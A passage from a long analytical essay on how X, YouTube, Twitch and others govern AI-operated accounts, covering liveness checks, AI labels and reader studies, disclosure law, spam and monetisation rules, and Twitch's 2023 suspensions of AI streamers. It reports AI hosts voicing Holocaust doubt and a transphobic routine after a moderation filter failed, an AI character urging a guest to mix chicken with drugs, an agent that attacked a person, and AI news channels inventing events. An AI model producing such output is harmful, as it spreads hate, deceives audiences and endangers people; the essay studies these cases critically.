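The first row is uncertain because X's wording is unclear. The April rules ask for approval only for AI reply bots. But the "AI-Generated Content & Replies" entry in the developer guidelines requires approval before launch and seems to cover ordinary posts too. A later summary in the same guidelines mentions only replies. The narrower reading is probably right, since it matches the formal rules. But an operator who wrongly relied on it could lose the account, so it is sensible to ask X first.

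X says users "may not automatically post about trending topics", a rule it wrote to stop spammers from chasing attention. An AI poet that writes about the weather every day will eventually write about a storm that is trending in Ireland, and it would then break the rule without having changed its behavior. The operator could have the program check the list of trending topics and stay silent when the weather is on it, but the account would then post nothing on the days when people care most about the weather.

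Even if she avoids all this, she could still lose the account. Nobody taps a screen, so the poet fits Bier's February warning exactly. Its activity also looks automated, because it posts at the same time every day and never likes anything, as the rules prohibit automated likes. An operator who broke the rules by adding random delays and a few likes might attract less suspicion. The automation rules don't exempt labelled accounts from liveness checks, and it is unclear how many of the 42,000 accounts that X removed in July had labels or approval. If X removed the poet by mistake, its operator would have to appeal and point to the April rules.

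### What a liveness check proves

If X did flag the poet, its operator would pick up her phone, record a selfie video and carry on as before. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technology behind such checks as a way to determine whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person physically present at the sensor. A photograph or a cardboard mask should fail. Passing the check shows that a person was in front of the camera for a few seconds, but not who wrote the account's earlier posts or who will write its later ones.

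With Face ID or Touch ID, the phone compares a face or fingerprint with one its owner stored earlier and reports whether they match. From a match, X can conclude that someone who can unlock the phone was there, but it does not learn the person's name. Shambaugh therefore could not have used such a check to find out who was running the agent that attacked him.

Part of the trouble is that X could be checking either whether a human manages the account or whether a human writes its posts. Hutchinson writes that suspect accounts must prove that a human is managing them. The woman who set up the weather poet can switch it off, so she manages it in that sense and can pass without lying. The check can't establish whether a human writes the posts, because the people behind a ghostwritten account and an AI-operated one can both provide a valid selfie.

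A liveness check should hinder large networks more than single accounts, because each account takes some of a person's time. But if a check takes 30 seconds, passing one for each of 42,000 accounts would take about 350 hours of work, which a profitable spam business could afford. X could raise that cost by repeating the checks or by detecting faces or phones that turn up too often. It would then need to keep or compare biometric data and allow for people who legitimately run several accounts. So liveness checks probably remove careless and very cheap bots and barely inconvenience a hobbyist with one AI character.

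A stricter human check would tie a person to each post. Gervais (2026) argues in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* that when AI agents seek approval, biometric verification should link a person's deliberate approval to a specific action. This makes sense for something like a bank transfer. On X it would mean a face scan for every post, which most human users would hate. It would also abolish AI-operated accounts by definition, because a person would have to approve each post, at least formally.

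### A network for people or for labelled agents

The best argument for keeping X for people is that readers go there to find out what other people think. If a hundred people who have seen a film reply to a review of it, readers learn something about what people thought of the film. They would learn almost nothing about that from a hundred replies by a language model, however well written. The model's replies cost almost nothing to produce, but each one takes up a reader's time and pushes a person's reply further down. Labels don't solve this, because readers still have to scroll past the labelled replies. A people-only rule also spares the platform from judging which bots are good enough to stay.

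A strict ban is hard to enforce, though, because X can easily find the accounts that declare themselves but has to guess about the rest. It therefore tends to remove honest operators first. Something similar happened to Taraschuk around the 2016 US election, when Twitter deleted all his art bots overnight. By 2021 his bots had more than four million followers and were posting nearly 250,000 artworks a month, so many people evidently wanted them.

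Supporters of labels can point to those followers, and to bots that found vaccine appointments or warned of earthquakes. They can also argue that labels make enforcement easier. Dante Clemons, who managed the label project at Twitter, said that "you get at the bad bots by solving for the good ones". If well-behaved operators label their accounts, running an unlabelled bot becomes a violation, and the platform can penalise it without deciding whether any of its posts were harmful. The label also names someone who can answer for the account, and GitHub had no such name in the Shambaugh case.

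Labelling only works if operators benefit from honesty. Under Bier's warning, an operator who labels an account admits that nobody is tapping the screen, so one who takes him seriously has a reason to leave the label off. X could remove that reason by promising not to suspend labelled accounts merely for being automated, and by using its liveness checks only on accounts that present themselves as human. X's position would also be easier to defend if it did not run its own AI account, Grok, which talks to users all day.

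The case for people-only rules is strong for replies and weak for posts. An unwanted reply intrudes on someone else's conversation. A labelled account that posts poems to people who chose to follow it takes very little from anyone else, apart from any space it gets in X's recommendations. The April rules draw roughly this line by allowing automated posts but requiring permission for AI replies, which is more sensible than a rule based on whether a person is tapping the screen.

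### How readers react to labels

Both sides tend to assume that a label changes how people read, but the evidence for that is mixed. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. The second experiment suggested that the label had this effect because people took it to mean that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

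Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found no such penalty in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

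The two results are compatible. A bare headline gives readers little to judge, so they may rely on the label, whereas an argument gives them reasons to assess. If that is right, labels would do more to reduce trust in an AI account's news items than to make its political arguments less persuasive. Both studies put the label next to the text. X's label appears on the profile but might not appear on posts, so many readers who see a post in their feed could miss it. Neither study tested an account that people follow for months, such as that of Neuro-sama, whose fans know she is an AI and watch in large part for that reason.

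Readers in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment assumed that nobody had checked the text, and for an AI-operated account that assumption is correct. The word "automated" is too broad to convey this, because it applies equally to a program that copies earthquake readings from a sensor and to one that makes things up. A label such as "AI writes these posts and nobody checks them first" would be more useful, although few operators would display it voluntarily.

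### Moltbook, Reddit and Bluesky

Moltbook, which appeared in January 2026, reverses X's policy. According to Willison, its homepage presents it as "A Social Network for AI Agents" where humans are welcome to observe. Most of its early members ran on OpenClaw, the free agent software behind Moore's X account and the agent that attacked Shambaugh. An operator gives the agent a file of instructions, called a skill, which it uses to join and post. *Agents Unleashed*, an article on the excitement around the site, shows a post titled "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?"

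A reader of that post can't be sure that an agent came up with it. In February 2026, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way of verifying that an "agent" was an AI. People could write posts themselves or tell their agents what to write. X has an easier problem because it can ask someone to wave at the camera, while no gesture could show Moltbook that a human was *not* involved. Moltbook's agents-only rule does mean that nobody there can complain that they expected to be talking to people.

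Reddit and Bluesky both try to mix people and bots. Reddit announced in March 2026 that it would put an "App" label on permitted automated accounts and ask accounts that behaved suspiciously to confirm that a human was behind them. This officially accepts bots that are open about being automated and aims the human check at accounts that claim to be people, which is close to what would suit the weather poet. Bluesky relies more on voluntary compliance. Its guidance asks developers to label their bots and limit the bots' interactions to users who have tagged them. X imposed nearly the same condition on replies in February, but built it into the API so that developers cannot ignore it.

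### What the law requires operators to disclose

The law may require an operator to disclose the AI regardless of the platform's rules. The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. It divides duties between the provider of an AI system, who develops it and offers it under their own name, and the deployer, who uses it in the course of their work. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output in a form that other software can detect.

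Deployers have to disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that edits its AI drafts can use this exception, but an AI-operated account can't because no one reviews what it publishes. An automated account that summarises council meetings for a local news company would need to say that an AI writes the summaries.

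The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its duties for high-risk systems. The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI stayed on schedule, but providers whose generators were already on the market got a few extra months to add the machine-readable marks. The woman in Cork probably has little to worry about, because the Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. She might count as the provider of a small AI system if her poet chats with its readers, but the label and the bio should then be enough.

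California's bot law is older and much narrower. It has applied since July 2019 and defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person, a definition that fits AI-operated accounts well. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable under it. The law does not require platforms to find or label bots, and it does not cover bots that deceive people for other reasons. An AI account that poses as a lonely widower to collect sympathetic replies would break X's rule against bots that impersonate humans, but it would probably be legal in California if it sold nothing and stayed out of elections.

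## Judging a channel by how its videos are made: the rules of YouTube

YouTube looks for signs of mass production in a channel's videos. Unlike X, it has mostly not checked whether a person is behind the account. It lets AI run a channel from start to finish, but it can stop paying the channel, or remove it, if the videos are too similar.

Some of YouTube's rules cover what a video says, and they apply no matter who says it. Since October 2025, for example, YouTube has removed videos that falsely claim tobacco is not addictive, whether a doctor or a synthetic voice makes the claim. Other rules cover how a video is made, and a video can break them even if everything it says is true and polite. YouTube can treat a channel as spam, for instance, if its owner uses software to produce a thousand harmless videos about Roman baths.

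Rules about how videos are made suit YouTube's problem with automated channels. People upload more than 20 million videos a day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). Nobody could check the claims in all of them, but software can spot hundreds of videos that share a script and a soundtrack. Most of the AI video that people call "slop" is dull and plentiful but probably breaks no rule about speech. A reviewer comparing near-identical videos also doesn't have to judge the intent behind a synthetic voice.

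### From spam to "inauthentic content"

YouTube had rules against mass production long before AI could run a channel. Its *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies*, which it was still publishing in May 2026, banned "auto-generated content that computers post without regard for quality or viewer experience". That description fits a careless AI-run channel well, but the policy allowed automation if someone cared about the result. YouTube could respond by cutting off the channel's income or terminating the channel. For some violations it would instead remove the video and issue a warning or a strike. A separate rule on "repetitious content" concerned only money. A channel whose videos were nearly all the same could not earn through the YouTube Partner Program, which gives creators a share of YouTube's revenue.

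In 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic content altered or generated with AI. Creators answer a question when uploading, and viewers then see a label. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* said that most labels would appear in the expanded description, with a more prominent one on the video itself for sensitive topics such as health and elections. At first there were no penalties. Under YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, YouTube may now apply the label itself, remove content or suspend creators from the Partner Program if they consistently fail to disclose. YouTube may also label a video automatically if its systems detect AI or if the file carries C2PA metadata, a standard record of how a file was made.

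This duty applies only to realistic content. A creator must disclose a fake tornado approaching a real city, but not an animated missile in a cartoon or the use of AI to write a script. A cartoon AI streamer could therefore talk all day without a label, even if no person had approved its words. A film-maker who carefully directs one realistic AI shot of a surfer in Maui, however, must disclose it. YouTube's label applies to a single video, not to the whole account as on X, and it doesn't show who, if anyone, checked the words.

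On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content". It covered videos that seemed to come from a template with little variation, or that someone could easily reproduce at scale. One example was AI content made with generic templates and without the creator's own insights. Many creators took the new name to mean that using AI could cost them their income. PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes* reports that YouTube replied that creators could still use AI tools to make authentic content, and that it had never paid for mass-produced videos.

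"Inauthentic" was a poor name for what YouTube's rule covers, since "authentic" means honest on X. An AI channel that was completely honest about itself could be "inauthentic" on YouTube because its videos were too similar, while a deceptive channel with varied videos could pass.

### How losing income works

A channel that breaks these monetisation rules stays online but stops earning. YouTube's reviewers can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those that make up most of its viewing time. If they find a violation, the operator can lose advertising income, paid memberships and Super Chat, a feature that lets viewers pay to highlight their messages. YouTube may also withhold money the channel has already earned and stop paying the operator's other channels. The operator can appeal, or reapply later.

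This penalty suits an automated channel that exists to make money, because it removes the operator's reason for running the channel. It works even though the AI doesn't understand it. An AI streamer would also lose the paid messages that are part of its act. But the penalty does little to someone who is spreading propaganda or advertising their own products, and nothing to a small channel that has never earned anything. The videos also stay up for anyone to watch.

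### The terminations of 2026

YouTube has removed some large AI channels. In December 2025, it terminated two for misleading viewers with fake film trailers (*YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels*, 2025). On 21 January 2026, its chief executive, Neal Mohan, made fighting low-quality AI video a top priority for the year (Bloomberg, *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026*, 2026). Within days, there was news of a larger purge, which Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, put at 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views.

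Those numbers come from Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software. Kapwing had listed the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers, and it later found that some had disappeared. According to Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels*, 11 of the 16 were gone, while the other five still existed but had no videos. So YouTube terminated at most 11 of them, and either YouTube or the owners may have removed the videos from the other five. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) gives a different total from Kapwing, with at least 18 channels either deleted or with their videos hidden. Kapwing also estimated that the 16 channels had together earned about $9.8 million a year, or roughly $600,000 each, but it used midpoint figures from the statistics site Social Blade, so the real earnings could be quite different.

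YouTube confirmed much less. IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* reports that a spokesperson said the company had terminated several channels for breaking its spam policies. This supports the general story but not Kapwing's total, and it doesn't show how many of the channels were AI-operated in the strict sense.

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, a 2026 paper by Google researchers Liu, Orten and colleagues, reports removals on a far larger scale, with a system at "a major Online Video Platform" leading to the termination of 130,000 channels in six months. Outlook Respawn's *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months* notes that Google has not confirmed that the platform is YouTube. One part of the system looks for accounts that seem to be related, and another looks for patterns typical of synthetic spam. A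 language model helps the system recognise new kinds of spam. Liu and colleagues argue that moderation based on content alone fails because spammers can use AI to make every copy of a video slightly different.

The 130,000 channels belonged to 50,000 clusters, an average of fewer than three channels per cluster. Plenty of honest people run two or three channels, and Outlook Respawn raises the concern that creators with several legitimate channels could be terminated by mistake. The number of terminations doesn't show how many were mistakes.

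### New wording and new measures

In July 2026, YouTube dropped the word "inauthentic" and divided the policy into three categories: generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and AI personas on sensitive topics. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* notes that all three affect a channel's income but not whether its videos stay online. The earlier version let a channel earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell that its videos differed. The new version also requires each video to offer creative, educational or other value, which gives reviewers more room to judge quality. The off-putting category includes endless scenes of animals in distress and realistic footage of a celebrity death that never happened.

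The category on AI personas is the closest YouTube has come to a rule about AI speakers, and it depends partly on what they talk about. A channel can't earn money from an AI "doctor" who gives health advice or from AI podcast hosts who recommend investments. The policy is less clear about openly artificial characters. It first describes any AI persona that delivers information on a sensitive topic, but then refers to content that "presents itself as a human expert". A cartoon AI streamer that suggested a cream for a viewer's rash would fit the first description but not the second.

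YouTube says none of this was new. Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content* quotes the chief, Matt Halprin, as saying, "I’m not here today to announce any kind of a new policy". But in June, YouTube's monetisation page did not mention AI personas. Reviewers may already have been refusing to pay AI doctors under a broader category, but an operator could not have learned that from the page.

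By July, YouTube had also rewritten its *Spam Policy*, which now bans "automated or synthetic mass-production", meaning the use of AI or other tools to make large numbers of similar videos with minimal changes. Its example is a channel where many videos have identical background music and repetitive AI images, with an AI-written script read aloud in each. YouTube can terminate such a channel, but the example is hard to tell apart from the templated AI content that only loses a channel its income under the monetisation policy. The difference seems to be volume, because the spam policy refers to flooding the platform. YouTube gives no number, though, so an operator can't know how many such videos would put the whole channel at risk.

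In October, YouTube began testing a gentler procedure for some channels that face termination for spam. Oberoi (2026), in *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*, explains that the owner gets 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or can delete the channel's entire library. Owners who delete everything can keep their subscribers, the channel's name and its right to earn money. That would be a terrible loss for a person who spent eight years making the videos, but an operator whose software can make another library in a week would lose little, since the subscribers are worth more to that operator than the videos. If YouTube adopts the procedure permanently, it should probably watch what automated channels upload next before letting them earn again.

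Of YouTube's rules, the one it adopted for music in December depends most purely on how the work is made. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, reports that YouTube is excluding "tracks that are fully AI" from subscription payouts so that more of the money goes to human artists. Neither quality nor repetition affects eligibility, so even a beautiful and original AI song gets nothing from subscriptions. Hutchinson notes that the rule raises the question of how much AI is too much. A musician who writes the lyrics and generates the rest might not know whether the song qualifies.

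The music rule also weakens YouTube's promise to creators that disclosing AI won't affect a video's audience or its ability to earn money. YouTube requires them to disclose AI music when it is the main focus of a video. Strictly speaking, a musician now loses the subscription money because of how the track was made, whether or not it has a label. But a musician who successfully hides the AI may keep getting paid, so honesty has become a greater disadvantage, much as it has for labelled bots on X.

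### Creators who never show their faces

Many people make videos without appearing in them, talking over maps, drawings or game footage, sometimes because they value their privacy. Their videos can look a lot like those of an automated channel. Constantin reports the complaint that YouTube's campaign is hurting these "faceless" creators even when they make everything themselves, because its recommendation algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera. A creator who loses recommendations may get no notice and no decision to appeal against. The harm is hard to prove from outside, since a channel can lose viewers for many reasons, and nobody appears to have measured how many faceless channels have suffered.

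YouTube's written rules give the complaint some support. Its policy on reused content (material taken from elsewhere) says that a channel can lose all its income if reviewers "cannot clearly tell that you made the content". Appearing in the video counts in a creator's favour. YouTube also accepts an explanation of what the creator added, so creators can stay off camera, but those who do need to explain more.

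YouTube does not seem to have answered faceless creators directly. Its general reply to worried creators has been that its rules have not changed and that people may use AI in original work. This is reassuring for someone who writes their own scripts and uses an AI voice, but it does not help a creator who used no AI and was mistaken for a machine.

YouTube is testing a survey in which viewers rate AI slop on a five-point scale, which could make such mistakes more common. Constantin describes concerns about the survey's accuracy and about whether Google will use the answers to train its own video models. Viewers are good at judging whether a video bored them but much less reliable at judging how it was made. For example, a person who narrates stock footage in a flat voice may sound like AI. It would be safer to use the survey to measure quality than to treat it as evidence that a channel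 is automated.

### A harmless AI channel and a harmful one

Suppose the woman in Cork expands her weather poet to YouTube. Every morning, software writes a poem, generates a picture of the sky and uploads a thirty-second video with the same piano music as the day before. The channel does no harm, but it closely resembles the example in the spam policy. Because it posts only one short video a day, YouTube would probably leave the channel up but refuse to pay her for it.

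Now suppose she replaces the poet with a more capable AI that invents a different story each day, with new characters, pictures and music. The channel is no longer repetitive, but YouTube's policy also says that a video made with automated tools must "demonstrate your creative vision". She thought of the channel, but she had no vision for Tuesday's story and hasn't seen it yet. On a strict reading, the channel could not earn money however good it became. In practice, reviewers see the videos and not how they were made, so they would probably let it earn money.

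Outside music, YouTube's production rules mostly measure sameness. Sameness was a good sign of automation when software could only fill in templates, but it becomes less reliable as models get better at varying what they make.

The same weakness helps harmful channels. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels whose synthetic hosts imitated news reports and occasionally included invented events. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found signs of coordination such as duplicated videos and synchronised posting. If the operators had given each channel its own scripts, hosts and schedule, most of those signs would have disappeared, but the channels would still have reported invented events.

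Some of YouTube's other rules might still apply to a better-disguised version. The operators would have to disclose realistic footage of an invented event, and they could lose their income for deceiving viewers with it. A cartoon presenter who calmly read out a false report might not break either rule. YouTube would need a rule against the false claim itself, and it has those for only some subjects, such as medicine and certain elections. Tracing related accounts, as Liu and colleagues propose, could expose a disguised network but not a dishonest channel that operates alone.

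Removal can also come late. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) reports that YouTube suspended most of a group of AI news channels while researchers were still investigating them. By then, the channels' misleading videos about Canadian politics had reached millions of people.

### AI hosts on live streams

YouTube's published policies have no rule specifically for channels run entirely by AI or for AI hosts of live streams. Its monetisation policies treat a live stream as a video, so a channel can lose its income if its stream is repetitive. 404 Media's *AI Generated Boring History Videos Are Flooding YouTube* describes an AI-made history channel that streamed around the clock for weeks. The policies could affect that channel, but they would hardly affect an AI like Neuro-sama, whose conversations with viewers differ every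 night.

In February 2026, YouTube announced that it would reduce the number of live streams a channel can broadcast at once. This may hinder an operator who runs dozens of AI streams from one channel, but not an operator with a single AI host. In its older spam policy, YouTube told channel owners to "actively monitor their live streams" and correct problems promptly. The instruction appeared in a passage about unauthorised third-party material. YouTube could easily have extended it to AI hosts, but the current *Spam Policy* omits it.

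YouTube's production rules don't address an AI host that insults a religious group in the middle of an otherwise original stream. YouTube has to apply its ordinary speech rules, which also cover AI content, and give the channel a strike as it would if a person had made the insult.

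## Suspending an AI streamer: the cases on Twitch

In early 2023, Twitch suspended two such AI hosts within four weeks, each for 14 days. Each had said something on a live stream that appeared to break the rules on hateful conduct. The operators explained themselves to fans and reporters, but Twitch did not answer reporters' initial questions, so some of what people believe about these cases is guesswork.

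### Neuro-sama's two weeks off air

Vedal first released Neuro-sama in 2018 as a program that played the rhythm game *osu!*, and it became famous as a talking VTuber in December 2022. Morrissy's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama Banned From Twitch After Holocaust Denial Comment* dates Neuro-sama's remark doubting the Holocaust to a stream on 28 December. Vedal acted before Twitch did. According to Kotaku (2023), he immediately worked on the channel's chat filters and on Neuro-sama's responses.

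Twitch suspended the channel on 11 January, two weeks after the remark. On the channel page, Twitch cited only a violation of its guidelines or terms of service. Vedal told fans the suspension would last two weeks and that he was "not sure why something about hateful conduct". He planned to appeal, find out more and use the time for upgrades.

Most people assumed that Twitch suspended Neuro-sama for the Holocaust remark. Sportskeeda's *Viral AI Twitch streamer Neuro-sama gets banned* quotes the guess "Probably the holocaust comment". That is a good guess because Twitch's hateful conduct policy names Holocaust denial and the remark had gone viral about a week before the suspension. But two weeks is a long time for a live platform to take to act, and Neuro-sama may have said something else in the meantime that got less attention. The remark also expressed doubt, which is a little weaker than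 denial, although a reviewer could reasonably treat the two alike. Later accounts tend to leave out the uncertainty about the cause. Hu and Freeman, for example, write that Twitch banned the channel for hateful conduct after statements that included scepticism about the Holocaust, and most readers will take that scepticism as the cause.

Vedal had already tried to fix the problem behind the Holocaust remark before the suspension began. If Twitch was punishing something else, he had two weeks to improve the AI without knowing which sentence was responsible.

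Nobody seems to have explained publicly how the AI came to make the remark. Tubefilter's *It’s happening* (2026) says that Vedal built Neuro-sama independently of ChatGPT, using the Unity development platform, C# and Python. Those tools could run the character and connect its parts, but they don't explain much about why a language model produced particular words. A model playing a flippant character might use "not sure if I believe it" to dodge any question. The idea might also have come from internet text or from earlier messages in the chat.

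The channel returned on 25 January, exactly two weeks after it went down, so if Vedal appealed, the appeal didn't shorten the suspension. He had promised fans that Neuro-sama would be "better than ever", which could equally refer to its singing or its safety. The stronger filters are the only relevant safeguard he is known to have added, and he began work on them before the suspension. Kotaku pointed out that he couldn't make the AI completely safe without losing some of its appeal, because many viewers watched to see it go off script.

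The suspension did no obvious lasting damage. Neuro-sama had nearly 100,000 followers when Twitch suspended it and nearly a million by January 2026. On 5 January, it had more than 160,000 active subscriptions, the most on Twitch, while the human streamer Jynxzi had about 74,000. It reached that total during a Hype Train, an event that lasts as long as viewers keep buying subscriptions and other gifts, so the total may have fallen soon after. Hu and Freeman rank it eighth on Twitch's all-time list by peak subscriptions, and it is the only non-human streamer in the top 20.

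### Nothing, Forever and the wrong model

*Nothing, Forever* was an animated imitation of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, made by Mismatch Media. Its software generated new scenes around the clock, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the text. Episodes began with a stand-up routine by Larry Feinberg, a character modeled on Jerry Seinfeld. Vice's *AI-Generated ‘Seinfeld’ Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* reports that tens of thousands of people were watching the show by February 2023.

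One Sunday night that month, Davinci, the most capable version of GPT-3 and the one the show normally used, had an outage, and the show started cycling through empty rooms. To stay on the air, the staff switched to Curie, a less capable version. Larry then came on stage, complained that nobody was laughing and said he was thinking of doing a routine about how being transgender was a mental illness, or a joke that transgender people were ruining society. Still nobody laughed, so he thanked the audience and stopped. Twitch soon suspended the channel for 14 days.

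The words that caused this suspension are easier to identify than those in Neuro-sama's case. A creator called Xander told fans that it was "due to what Larry Feinberg said tonight during a club bit". Vice still treated the connection as unconfirmed because Twitch had not replied. Xander may have read the reason in Twitch's notice or inferred it from the timing, but the suspension followed the routine so quickly that he was very probably right.

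The makers gave two different explanations for why nothing had stopped the routine. That night, a staff member wrote that OpenAI's content moderation tools had worked with Davinci but failed with Curie. Shaver, in *AI Seinfeld banned on Twitter over transphobic jokes*, quotes Skyler Hartle, one of the show's creators, as telling Kotaku, "We mistakenly believed we were correctly leveraging OpenAI's tools for content moderation". Such tools protect a show only if its own software sends them each line and acts on the result.

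The two explanations call for different fixes. If the staff member was right, the tool was running but missed Curie's jokes, so dropping Curie, as the staff promised, would help. If Hartle was right, the show may never have had a working check and may have avoided trouble only because Davinci rarely wrote anything bad enough. Dropping Curie would then remove what set off the problem that night, but nothing would stop Davinci's next offensive line from airing. Hartle's explanation is more believable because it came after the staff had more time to investigate and because it makes the company look worse.

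The operators could have left the empty rooms on screen or ended the stream, but they put a weaker model in front of a large audience, apparently without testing how it would behave. Nothing in their explanation suggests that a viewer provoked the routine. This makes it a purer case of operator error than Neuro-sama's remark, which was a reply to a viewer's question.

Twitch accepts satire that uses irony or ridicule to expose abusive behaviour, as long as the context is clear. A human comedian might have defended the routine on those grounds, by arguing that the joke was that Larry's material is hateful and nobody likes it. The makers appealed, but their public statements did not use this defence, which would have been odd because no one had intended any irony. Hartle said the team was "super embarrassed", and another staff member said the lines did not reflect anyone's opinions.

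Scripps News reported that the show returned on a Wednesday and that its creators had been working on a moderation tool while it was away. A 14-day suspension that began on a Sunday night would have ended on a Sunday or Monday. Unless Twitch lifted it early, the show was off the air for at least 16 days, the last of them after the suspension had ended. Hartle had earlier planned to get OpenAI's moderation working properly and to look for a second service as a backup. It isn't clear whether the new tool was that backup or a replacement.

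Both channels received much longer suspensions than some human streamers do. According to Tubefilter, the political streamer Hasan Piker has been suspended at least seven times, mostly for only a few days. A two-week suspension also takes more airtime from a show that never stops. *Nothing, Forever* lost at least 336 hours, while someone who streams six hours a day would have lost 84. Twitch evidently didn't see the absence of a human speaker as much reason for leniency in either case. But two cases are too few to show that it treats AI channels more harshly, especially since it considers hateful conduct a serious offence.

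These are still the best-documented suspensions of AI streamers. Hu and Freeman's 2026 paper uses the Neuro-sama suspension to show how hard it is to make an AI streamer follow a platform's rules, and mentions no later suspension. AI streamers have probably come close to breaking the rules since then. One viewer in the study said that Evil, a second AI character on Neuro-sama's channel, kept telling a human guest to mix chicken with drugs because it would make good content. Twitch prohibits encouraging physically harmful behaviour, even as a joke, if someone could reasonably be expected to get hurt. The paper doesn't mention a penalty, but the viewer's one-line summary may leave out context that made the incident harmless.

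### What Twitch's rules say about AI performers

At the end of December 2025, Twitch's *Community Guidelines* still had no rule about AI performers, and they didn't require Vedal to tell viewers that an AI chooses Neuro-sama's words. They prohibited deepfakes that insult or sexualise people, whoever makes them. They also had a dress code for VTubers, which required Neuro-sama's avatar to cover its hips. Gutelle (2024) saw the dress code as an attempt to please advertisers and thought it might annoy VTubers.

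Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, has spoken about AI mainly to reassure human streamers. EarlyGame's *Twitch CEO* quotes him saying that "AI isn’t going to substitute for our creators" because viewers form emotional attachments to people. In June 2026, he said that live streaming "keeps humans at the centre" (Mc Gillion, 2026, *Twitch CEO says AI can assist streamers, not replace them*). By then, an AI had already been Twitch's most subscribed-to streamer. Still, EarlyGame notes that AI channels make up only a tiny fraction of Twitch, so the company may have seen little need for special rules.

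In August 2026, Twitch also declined to introduce a different kind of AI label, after announcing that Amazon would train AI models on streams unless streamers opted out. Grayson (2026) explains in *Twitch Won’t Label Which Streams Are And Aren't Using AI* that Twitch would not mark which streamers had opted out, and that some streamers had begun adding tags such as "NoAI" to their own streams. Those tags show that a streamer objects to AI or has opted out, but they weren't designed to tell viewers whether the voice on a stream belongs to a person.

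Without a special rule, an AI's operator has to rely on the general ones. Twitch holds streamers responsible for everything on their streams, but promises not to suspend those who act in good faith to remove abuse from "third parties and external sources". The makers of *Nothing, Forever* could have tried to use this exception, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had written the lines and they believed a filter was running, but they would probably have failed. Twitch's examples of good faith include banning viewers from the channel and using AutoMod, its automatic chat filter. These measures deal with people who intrude on a stream, whereas the makers had chosen GPT-3 to write their show. The exception fits better when a viewer tricks an AI into reading out an insult that the viewer typed.

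That risk may have grown in 2026, when Twitch began letting streamers who broadcast on several platforms at once combine their chats on screen. *Twitch introduces two new ban types, loosens multistreaming rules* (Mundia, 2026) reports that streamers remain liable for inappropriate messages in the combined chat, whichever platform they come from. An AI that answers a combined chat may take prompts from people Twitch cannot suspend because they have no Twitch accounts.

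Twitch is much stricter about random video chats, in which a website connects the streamer to one stranger after another. It prohibits streaming them because the streamer can't control what viewers will see. An operator who leaves an AI talking overnight can't fully control what viewers will hear, either. However, software can check an AI's sentence before the voice speaks it, which is harder to do with a stranger on a live camera. This suggests that a reasonable rule would allow AI hosts only with a working filter or a person watching. *Nothing, Forever* would have broken that rule, though its makers would have thought they were following it.

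The guidelines also contain a useful model for removing a channel without blaming anyone. If a streamer loses control of a broadcast, for example because of a medical emergency or police action, Twitch temporarily removes the channel. It could do the same when an AI malfunctions. That would stop the harm at once, and Twitch could decide on any penalty after someone had worked out what went wrong. An operator who noticed the fault first could request the removal.

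### From unexplained bans to split suspensions

Vedal's confusion in January 2023 was typical of the time. Twitch used to ban streamers without telling them why, according to Tubefilter's *Twitch is getting backlash for its bans (and unbans)* (2025). After Clancy took over in 2023, it began telling them exactly what behaviour had led to a suspension. Twitch now also lets streamers see the chat message or piece of video behind a penalty, according to Lindsey Gamble's *Twitch Updates Its Enforcement System to Include Expiration Periods for Violations*. The same update made most violations expire.

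Seeing the clip probably helps an AI's operator more than it helps a human streamer. Human streamers often remember what they said, or can at least guess which remark caused the trouble, but an operator who was asleep may have twelve hours of speech to search. With the clip, the operator can find the moment in the software's records and check what the viewer asked, which model answered and whether the filter ran. That information could have helped Vedal in 2023.

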